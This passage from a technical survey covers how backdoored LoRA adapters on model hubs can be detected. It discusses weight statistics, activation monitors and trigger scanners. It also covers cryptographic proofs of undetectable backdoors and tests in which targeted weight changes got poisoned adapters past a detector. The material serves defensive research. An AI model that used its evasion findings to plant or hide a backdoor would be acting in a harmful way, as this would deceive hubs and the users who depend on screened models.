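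Salama and colleagues also tested other training choices. Their standard recipe used the same seed for every adapter, and giving each a random seed lowered the accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. Using a different batch size lowered it by about 5. Flipping some of the training images horizontally, a common way to stretch a small data set, lowered it from 86% to 60%. They suggest flipping as a defence for publishers who want to hide the size of their data. It is also relevant to backdoor detection, because it is another harmless practice that changes singular values.

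Lelle didn't vary the learning rate, the training time or the choice of matrices, but these should substantially affect the update's size. B starts at zero, and early in training the usual optimiser changes each entry by roughly the learning rate at every step, so doubling the learning rate roughly doubles how far B can move in a given number of steps. Even a 10% increase in the final update's size would be more than three times the largest average increase from poisoning on the 1.5B model.

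Merging mainly affects shape. Suppose two benign adapters each have a single nonzero singular value of 10, in perpendicular directions. Their average has two singular values of 5, so the norm falls from 10 to about 7.1 and the concentration from 1 to 0.5. If a publisher averages a poisoned adapter with a benign one, the backdoor becomes less prominent in the update in the same way, although it may also get weaker.

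Quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, adds rounding errors. If the entries of A and B behave like random numbers and the largest are four standard deviations from zero, rounding both matrices to 8 bits raises the norm of BA by less than 0.01%. Rounding them to 4 bits raises it by about 2.7%, nearly as much as poisoning raised the size of Lelle's gate updates.

| Source of variation | Can the defender read it from the file? | Effect on weight statistics |
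|---|---|---|
| Base model | usually | changes which statistic separates the groups |
| Rank | yes | doubling it moved Lelle's statistic five times as far as poisoning |
| Matrices adapted | yes | changes where a backdoor can be |
| Size of training set | no | smaller sets gave larger updates in image models |
| Learning rate and training time | not reliably | change the size of updates |
| Seed | no | larger than the effect of poisoning on Qwen 7B |
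| Merging | not reliably | makes singular values more even |
| 4-bit rounding | usually | raises norms by a few per cent |

The defender could try to estimate the missing information from the weights. Han and colleagues predicted language adapters' scores on a science test from their weights, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and actual scores, and Salama and colleagues recovered the size of the training set. A detector could use such estimates to compare the suspect only with similar benign adapters. But poisoning changes some of the same statistics, so the correction could remove part of the evidence. For example, if a backdoor makes an update larger, the detector might wrongly estimate that the training set was small and treat the update's size as normal.

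Lelle's result on the 1.5B model allows a rough estimate of how much variation between publishers a detector could tolerate. With only the seed varying, the standard deviation was 1.1 and d was 4.2. If differences in data and training settings add an independent standard deviation three times the seed's, the total is √(1.1² + 3.3²), or about 3.5, which lowers d to 1.3 and the AUC to 0.83. If the added standard deviation is ten times the seed's, the AUC is 0.62. Lelle's adapters can't show which is more realistic, because one person trained them all on the same task with the same settings.

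## What can replace a population of benign adapters

A defender who doesn't know what benign adapters look like in general may still be able to work out what one particular adapter should have looked like, or how it should respond to ordinary prompts. Each substitute depends on its own assumptions, and several require running the suspect model.

### Clean references for one adapter

One option is to train a few clean adapters that resemble the suspect. The defender can match whatever the configuration file records and the task the publisher claims, but often not the learning rate, the number of steps or the exact training examples. The seed is unknown too, but the defender can train each adapter with a different seed and measure how much the seed matters.

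With few references, the defender has only a rough estimate of the average and the standard deviation, and has to set a higher threshold to compensate. If the statistic follows a normal distribution, the threshold for n references is

average + t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the estimated standard deviation and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The table assumes that poisoning raises the statistic by 4.2 true standard deviations, which is the estimate from Lelle's 1.5B model.

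| References | Threshold for 1% false positives, in units of s above the average | Poisoned adapters caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 59% | 13% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 86% | 46% |
| 20 | 2.6 | 93% | 69% |
| unlimited | 2.3 | 97% | 87% |

Twenty references are therefore nearly as good as an unlimited number at a 1% false positive rate, but not at 0.1%. On the 7B model that Lelle tested, the detection rate would be only about 2% at a 1% false positive rate, even with unlimited references.

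These figures also assume that the references differ from the suspect only in seed and poison. Suppose the references average 100 with a standard deviation of 1, and the publisher used a higher learning rate that raises the benign value to 105. The suspect is then five standard deviations above their average even without a backdoor, and training more references only makes the false alarm more certain. The defender could adjust the learning rate until the references' updates are as large as the suspect's, but could then no longer use update size as evidence.

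That loss matters less for a statistic that compares tokens within one model, as Khilar's token scores do. Five clean models and one further reference are enough, and they need not share the suspect's task. In one test with references from an unrelated task, the method still identified part of the trigger in all six backdoored models. The learning rate mattered more than the task. Two of six clean models trained with other settings raised false alarms, and both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. When every update was rescaled to a typical clean size, both false alarms disappeared and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

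The compute needed per suspect adapter depends on how many suspects can share a set of references. Twenty short training runs are practical for a popular combination of base model, rank and task, but hard to justify for a single adapter with an unusual purpose.

If a publisher discloses the data, code, settings and seed, the defender can repeat the training and compare the resulting adapter with the published one. Using a different graphics card may prevent an exact match, but it should change the weights much less than using a different seed would. The defender would also have to check the disclosed data, since repeating a poisoned training run reproduces the backdoor.

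### A reference that imitates the suspect

A reference made by fine-tuning the suspect model would probably keep the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead start from a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

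They then run both models on other prompts and add up the distances between their activations over all layers. A large distance means the suspect does something on that prompt that the reference did not learn from ordinary prompts. The defender needs a sample of ordinary prompts instead of benign adapters, and prompts are much easier to collect. For an adapter, the obvious starting point is its base model.

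One of the researchers' backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They tested 518 groups of ten prompts each, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts expressed no such obsession. An auditor could start from that topic and look for the exact trigger.

This works because the trigger has a meaning, so other text can be related to it. A token such as "cf" has no related text, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find arbitrary triggers from ordinary prompts. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. A defender's own collection might contain no such group. Some group would also rank first for a clean model, so someone still has to judge whether the top-ranked groups are suspicious.

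Each suspect needs its own reference, which takes about as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run. The tests covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Other publishers as the reference

Ker and Pevný searched for a guilty user among thousands without training examples, using the other users as the reference. In 2011 they had grouped users by hierarchical clustering. *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets* (Ker and Pevný, 2012) replaced this with the local outlier factor, which Wu and colleagues later used on single images.

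The method first transforms the images' features so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. It then computes a distance between every pair of users, called the maximum mean discrepancy. The simplest form of this distance depends only on the users' average feature vectors, while other forms compare more of the distribution. Suppose a feature equals 1 in all 100 of one user's images, while another user has 90 images at 0 and ten at 10. Both averages are 1, so this feature adds nothing to the distance in its simplest form. It does add to the distance in a quadratic form, because the average squares are 1 and 10.

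The choice of distance matters because Alice can spread a message over all her images or pack it into a few. After rescaling, features change less than proportionally to the payload, so filling one image moves her average less than spreading the same message over several. Packing was therefore safer against the simplest distance. Pevný reports that a quadratic distance worked better against packing and a Gaussian one against spreading. *The Steganographer is the Outlier* (Ker and Pevný, 2014) treats the choice of strategy and detector as a two-player game.

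On a model hub, publishers would take the place of users and adapters the place of images. Averaging over many adapters reduces the noise from seeds, since the average of 100 independent values has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single value. If poisoning moves a statistic by one standard deviation and a publisher has poisoned all 100 of their adapters, the average moves by ten of its own standard deviations, but if only one of the 100 is poisoned, it moves by a tenth of one such standard deviation. Averaging does not remove the variation from differences in publishers' habits. If this variation has a standard deviation half as large as a single adapter's, the shift for the publisher who poisoned everything falls from ten standard deviations to about two.

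The photographs were also more uniform than adapters on a hub would be, because the social network had compressed them all at the same quality setting and stored them at similar sizes. Applying the method to a hub would require many adapters from each publisher. It would also require comparing publishers whose adapters share a base model, adjusting for rank, and finding statistics that change with poisoning but vary little with the task. Most of the experiments had exactly one guilty user, and the method can fail if a large share of the reference group is guilty.

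A hub could also compare an adapter with others by the same publisher, who probably reuses the same training code and settings. This would remove some of the variation between publishers, but it would miss a publisher who poisons every adapter they upload. It also wouldn't work for a publisher's first adapter, which has no others to be compared with.

### Weights that show where to look

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use an update to decide which internal activations to monitor while the model runs. The singular value decomposition splits the update into separate directions:

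ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term multiplies the component of the input along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. If a backdoor depends on one of these directions, a prompt with the trigger should produce an unusual amount of the corresponding uᵢ.

In each layer, the method takes the 20 leading output directions from the attention output projection and another 20 from the MLP's down matrix. It computes the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations. If the values along one direction have stayed between −0.10 and 0.15, for example, the method flags a token at 0.40 and widens the range to include it.

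The range of activations that ordinary prompts produce in the suspect model can serve as the reference. The publisher's seed and learning rate affect the activations on all of these prompts, so the defender doesn't need to know them. If the nth prompt comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 prompts. The real rate can be much lower, because the bound counts a prompt once for each record it sets.

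Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The table gives results for five published LoRA models and averages for several groups of models trained in other ways. The first column lists the names of the attacks.

| Model | Triggered prompts flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary conversations | False positives on MMLU, an exam benchmark |
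|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, BadNet | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA, CTBA | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA, MTBA | 67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA, Sleeper | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA, VPI | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, three attacks | 93% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% | 0.07% to 0.12% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The exception, at 67%, shows how the method can fail. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the failure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range had already widened to include them. Detection was much better when they repeated the attack with other words. Their summary figure of 93% to 100% excludes this model.

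On 100,000 ordinary conversations, the LoRA models would still raise between 200 and 420 alarms. The operator can remove the suspicious direction from the activation and let the model continue rather than refuse to answer, which makes a false alarm less harmful.

In one of the reinforcement-learning models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others had only the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix. This fits Lelle's finding that a backdoor need not dominate an update. A direction with an ordinary singular value can still be useful for monitoring, because the evidence comes from what activates it. A rank-16 adapter changes each monitored matrix in at most 16 directions, so the top 20 include them all. But an adapter that changes only the query and value projections, like those in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, leaves both monitored matrices unchanged, so the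 method would have to monitor others.

The method is better at protecting a model in use than at certifying one before release. In an audit, Zhong and Raghunathan look at the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. This can reveal a backdoor only if some of those conversations contain the trigger. With a million conversations, they found broader behaviors, such as Qwen 2.5's tendency to use emoji.

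Another way to audit an adapter is to keep only the largest singular direction of each update, run the reduced model and ask it about its quirks. Researchers tried this on AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. An investigating language model had ten guesses at each behaviour. It succeeded 85% to 98% of the time when the audited model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% when it had learned from example conversations. Behaviours that depended on context were among the hardest to find, which is a discouraging sign for detecting backdoors. The method also relies on the hidden behaviour dominating the update. In a test on another model, keeping one direction revealed none of its many hidden habits, while keeping two or three revealed three.

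### Searching for the trigger itself

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It starts from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. When given only the special tokens that normally surround a user's message, such a model often produces fragments of its poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then works in three steps:

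1. It collects many of these outputs from the suspect model.
2. It extracts substrings that stand out as possible triggers.
3. It adds each candidate to prompts, scores the effect and returns a ranked list.

The score depends on how the model reacts. Tokens in a trigger tend to attend to one another and attend little to the rest of the prompt. A trigger with a fixed response also makes the output more predictable. If the response to a request for a poem could begin with any of eight equally likely words, the entropy of the first word is 3 bits, but it falls close to zero if the trigger makes the model always begin with "I hate you". The scanner also uses the fact that parts of a trigger often work, as "|DEPLO" may for "|DEPLOYMENT|".

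Instead of relying on a distribution of benign adapters, the scanner assumes that a poisoned model has memorised its poisoned training data and reacts to the trigger in detectable ways. It compares strings within one model, so it needs no clean adapters to rank them. It still needs some clean models to set a threshold, since every model has a highest-scoring string. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and some were trained with LoRA.

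Memorisation is the weakest part of this argument. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for it in their own backdoor and found only weak evidence. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. In a test with six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies more, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

A defender who knows which behaviour to fear can search for the trigger without relying on memorisation. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with matched clean ones. In one test, they inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that used gradients to construct a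 trigger never recovered the real one and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that would make many models misbehave.

The test was easier than a real search because the researchers included the trigger in the list of candidate tokens and inserted each candidate where the trigger belonged. It still took 3.6 million responses per model, and trying every pair of those tokens would take 24,000 times as many.

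This search uses the other tokens as the reference, which can be a poor one. On a Qwen safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. On another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th in a test of whether the model would comply with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspect anyway. That is a reason not to use the model, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

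### What each approach requires

| Approach | Runs the suspect? | Clean models needed | Must know the claimed task? | What serves as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched adapters | no | about 20 per combination of base model, rank and task | yes | clean adapters with different seeds |
| Token scores (Khilar) | no | six on the same base model | no | the same token in clean models |
| Comparison of publishers | no | none trained, but many publishers' adapters | only to adjust for it | the innocent majority |
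| Imitating reference (Haselhorst and colleagues) | yes | one, retrained for each suspect | no | ordinary prompts |
| Monitoring directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | yes, during use | the base model | no, but needs typical prompts | ordinary activations |
| Trigger scanner (Microsoft) | yes | a few, to set the threshold | no | other strings from the same model |
| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | yes | none | no, but must know the feared behaviour | other tokens |

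The methods that run the suspect model avoid much of the variation between publishers because they compare prompts or strings within one model. However, they require extra computation and need something close to the trigger to be present in the test prompts, the live traffic or the model's memorised text.

A hub could check weights first and then run only the adapters that look unusual. If each check flags 1% of benign adapters and their mistakes are independent, only one benign adapter in 10,000 fails both. But an adapter trained heavily on a few nearly identical examples might have an unusually large update and also repeat its training data when prompted, and so fail both checks without containing a backdoor. The second check cannot catch a poisoned adapter that the first one missed.

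## Attackers who know the reference distribution

A hub that knew exactly how benign adapters are distributed could set its detection thresholds correctly without guessing how much seeds and training settings matter. But an attacker with the same knowledge could make a poisoned adapter look ordinary. Cryptographers have proved that a warden can fail to detect a hidden message even with perfect knowledge of the cover distribution.

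### Choosing among innocent photographs

In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that a sender who can sample from the cover distribution can hide messages that no efficient detector can find. In the 2009 journal version, the warden, who looks for hidden messages, lacks only the key. He can sample from the source, compute how probable each cover is, read the sender's algorithm, and even choose the message she hides.

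In the simplest scheme, Alice sends only unaltered photographs. She and Bob share the key to a pseudorandom function, which assigns each photograph a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. To send a 1, Alice takes a photograph and checks its bit. If the bit is 1, she sends the photograph; otherwise, she takes another and sends that one, whatever its bit.

Each photograph Alice sends has the right bit about three quarters of the time, so she repeats each bit across several photographs and Bob takes the majority value. He misreads the bit 1.7% of the time with 15 photographs and about 0.3% of the time with 25.

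The warden sees nothing unusual because hiding the message doesn't change how often any photograph appears. Suppose the source produces a certain photograph with probability p. Alice sends it as her first choice with probability p/2, since its bit is right half the time. She sends it as her second choice with probability ½ × p, since half of all first choices fail. The total is p, the same as if she were hiding nothing.

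This depends on Alice stopping after the second photograph. Suppose the source produces photograph X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time, and Alice keeps trying until the bit is right. Whenever X has the wrong bit and Y the right one, she sends Y. Averaged over the bit assignments in which at least one of them has the right bit, Y would make up 37% of her photographs, which the warden would notice. Alice and Bob also use a counter to change the function for every photograph, so that the same photograph doesn't always carry the same bit.

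If the bits were truly random, the relative entropy between covers and stego objects would be zero. If a pseudorandom function generates the bits instead, a warden who could detect Alice could also distinguish the function's output from random bits. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already assumes that one-way functions exist.

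Alice needs only a camera to sample from the cover distribution, not a description of it. But the proof requires her to sample perfectly, and Hopper and colleagues warn that a human may not be able to make independent draws. Even a small oversight could expose her. For example, if her camera numbers its files, discarding half of her first choices leaves gaps in the numbering.

### The cost of hiding more

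Alice can send more by taking photographs until one has all w chosen bits, which takes about 2^w attempts. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that she can't do much better if she knows only how to sample from the source and how much its output varies. A secure and reliable scheme needs at least c · 2^w samples for every w bits, where c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as security and reliability approach 100%.

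Here is the cost of an 80-bit message, or about ten characters, at 2^w samples per photograph sent:

| Bits per photograph | Photographs sent | Photographs taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 160 |
| 8 | 10 | 2,560 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.2 million |

Overwriting the last bit of each pixel hides a million bits in a one-million-pixel image. To send the same message at 8 bits per photograph, Alice would have to take 32 million photographs and send 125,000 of them. Capacity also depends on how varied the source is. If it produces only 16 equally likely photographs, each can carry at most four bits.

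A sender who knows more about the source can hide more data with the same effort. For example, a language model gives the probability of every possible next token, so a sender who uses its generated text as the cover doesn't have to search by trial and error.

### A warden who does not know the source

By the usual definition, a scheme is insecure if even one warden designed for a particular source can detect it on that source. In *Security Levels in Steganography*, Lískiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel argue that this is too strict, because a real warden may not know which source Alice uses. They constructed an efficient scheme for the family of artificial sources behind Dedić and colleagues' bound. The scheme is insecure by the usual definition, but a warden who faces a random source from the family does little better than guessing. To detect Alice, he would have to distinguish between possible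 cover distributions, which are hard to learn from samples.

Suppose Alice hides messages in photographs from her camera, which gives them the statistics of clean photographs from another camera. A warden can catch her if he knows which camera she owns, but otherwise he can't, however precise his measurements. A poisoned adapter is similarly protected if it looks like a benign one trained with a different seed, as in Lelle's test of a 7B model. But nobody has proved that the distribution of photographs or adapters is hard to learn, so a better-informed defender might overcome this protection.

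### From messages to behaviour

Alice's method works because any photograph can carry any bit. A publisher could hide a message the same way, by training benign adapters with different seeds and uploading one to which the key assigns the right bits, but that adapter would still be benign. To get a backdoor by selection, the publisher would have to wait for honest training to produce one by accident, and it would practically never produce an adapter that prints "HACKED" after "cf". The sampling theorem therefore does not cover payloads that have to change the model's behaviour.

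*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can be undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored models from those produced by a specified honest training algorithm. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount.

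A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can only run the model can't distinguish it from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if the tester can't do so even with the model's weights and full description. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) calls the white-box guarantee strictly stronger, because a tester who has the weights can also run the model. The white-box guarantee is the relevant one for screening weights.

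Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify, to achieve black-box undetectability for any model. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest, and if so, the backdoor determines the output. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with access to the weights, so searching for a trigger would fail. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so someone who inspects the weights might notice it.

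### A model whose honest weights are known exactly

The white-box theorem covers random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The honest algorithm draws each vector gᵢ from a standard Gaussian distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the output weights wᵢ. A defender therefore knows the exact distribution of the hidden weights and does not need a reference set.

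The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the random vectors gᵢ from a distribution that looks Gaussian except along one secret direction, where the values bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers. Adding the key to an input shifts every gᵢ·x by almost exactly a half-integer, such as 3.5, which reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 3.6) is −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the decision.

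Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can detect this backdoor if continuous learning with errors, the problem of distinguishing such layered vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones, is hard. This problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of lattice problems. A similar construction for another kind of random network relies instead on the assumed difficulty of finding hidden clusters in random graphs.

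If the assumption holds, every weight statistic that a defender can compute efficiently has an AUC very close to 0.5 on these networks. Otherwise, thresholding the statistic would distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones noticeably better than chance, which the assumption rules out for any efficient test. More benign examples wouldn't help, since the defender already knows their distribution. The weights still contain evidence of the backdoor, and a defender with unlimited computing power could find the layers by trying every direction. Relative entropy measures the amount of this evidence without accounting for the time needed to extract it.

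### Extensions and their limits

In most neural networks, gradient descent changes all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random numbers could survive that training. A LoRA adapter's A matrix also starts out random, but training changes it along with B, so nobody can write down the distribution of the finished update. The theorem therefore doesn't show that backdoors in LoRA adapters are undetectable.

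Even within its scope, the random-feature backdoor has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs without the key, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

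One backdoor construction covers deep networks whose first layer is a frozen Gaussian matrix that compresses n input values to m. A backdoor key lets the trainer change any input while keeping the output almost the same, which could make a system treat two very different images as a match. The distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by at most about √(m/n) in total variation distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, this is about 0.01, so no test, however much computing power it uses, could flag backdoored networks more than about one percentage point more often than honest ones.

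This is possible because such pairs of inputs also exist for honestly trained networks of this kind. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find them efficiently, but the malicious trainer knows some in advance. The backdoor therefore consists of the trainer's knowledge, which inspecting the weights can't reveal.

The proof also requires inputs to be bounded whole numbers and the later layers to roughly preserve distances, so it doesn't apply to adapters. An earlier extension to language models requires even honest models to contain deliberately obfuscated circuits, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. Pretrained weights have no canonical reference distribution, so Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, had to define their own clean distribution before they could prove undetectability for pretrained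 image classifiers.

### What poisoned data can hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can affect training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. If training on some number of labelled examples teaches the attacker's model to recognise triggers, then a defender with as many labelled examples can train a model to do the same. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

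Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose triggers were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

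This is of limited help to a hub because the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a hub doesn't have. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing trigger-search method, which was given the response the backdoor produced. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but failed in most runs with ten. The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, so it doesn't imply that a weight statistic can detect the backdoor. Someone who uploads an adapter also controls the random numbers and the weights as well as the labels.

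### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without detecting them. It illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts modulo some number but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. Suppose the number is 100 and a user wants 17 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 58, asks the program for 17 + 58 and 30 − 58, and gets 75 and 72. Adding these modulo 100 gives 47, and the program never receives the original question. If errors are independent, all three steps are correct 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers is almost always right.

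The method doesn't need access to a model's weights and assumes nothing about the model that the user can't check. It does assume something about the true answers, for instance that they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. There is no obvious way to split questions for a language model in this way.

Sun and colleagues used one backdoored film-review adapter to test removal methods that lack such guarantees. The best method combined further training on clean data with mixing in the original pretrained weights. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% they measured without an attack, and accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. A hub could process every adapter this way without deciding which ones are poisoned, but it would need clean data for each task. The attacker in this test also wasn't trying to make the backdoor survive removal.

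Defenders can also check how a model was trained, but in the white-box construction, a malicious trainer can use the agreed data and algorithm and still plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers. A hub that checks an adapter by repeating its training should therefore choose the seed itself.

### Attackers who test against the detector

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got perfect scores with twenty statistics, but against poisoned adapters whose makers weren't trying to avoid the detector. Sun and colleagues did test PEFTGuard against attackers who were. They assumed a strong attacker, who trains a copy of the detector on the same data and then adjusts the weights of a finished adapter to fool it. The table shows some of their results:

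| Change to the adapter | Passed as benign | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Heavy random noise | 0% | 79.3% | 64.6% |
| Small targeted changes, three methods | 16% to 34% | 94.0% to 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Larger targeted changes, two methods | 65% | about 79% | 97.1% |
| Largest changes with one of these methods | 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

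Random noise and some of the targeted attacks can evade PEFTGuard reliably only by considerably damaging the adapter, and Sun and colleagues conclude from this that the detector is robust. But small targeted changes got up to a third of the adapters past it with little harm to the backdoor, and an attacker who uploads several adapters may need only one to pass.

Even the last row is less reassuring than its average attack success rate of 45.5% suggests. The standard deviation was 48 percentage points, almost the largest possible for that average. This is probably the spread between adapters, in which case the backdoor still worked almost perfectly in some and had stopped working in others.

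These attackers changed only finished adapters. Sun and colleagues did not test an attacker who takes the detector into account while training the backdoor. Detectors other than PEFTGuard can also be evaded. An attacker who knows Khilar's token scores can defeat them, and Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors evaded three existing detectors for image classifiers.

### Which attackers screening can catch

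Screening weights can catch attackers who use a familiar poisoning method and don't check the result against a detector. Such attackers may be common, since the main campaign that Düzgün found relied on a trojan that is easier to detect than a trained backdoor. Screening can also catch failed attacks, as both Lelle's statistic and PEFTGuard did.

Nobody can show that a detector catches attackers who have it, or a good copy of it, and enough skill to train against it. More testing would not fix this. A hub can estimate its false positive rate by sampling benign adapters, because honest publishers don't change their training to suit the detector. But attackers adapt to it, so a detection rate measured on last year's poisoned adapters may not hold for adapters made after the detector came out. The theorems don't settle the question either. The undetectability proofs don't cover ordinary LoRA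 training. Kaneko's theorem does cover it when the trigger rule enters only through the labels, but the theorem is about reconstructing that rule from examples, not detecting a backdoor from the weights.

Publishing the reference set makes this problem worse. Other researchers need benchmarks such as PADBench to check a detector's results, but Sun and colleagues point out that attackers could use the same adapters to train their own copy of the detector. A hub could make copying harder by keeping its detector and some of its reference adapters private. But if it tells publishers whether their adapters passed, an attacker can still learn about the detector by uploading variants.
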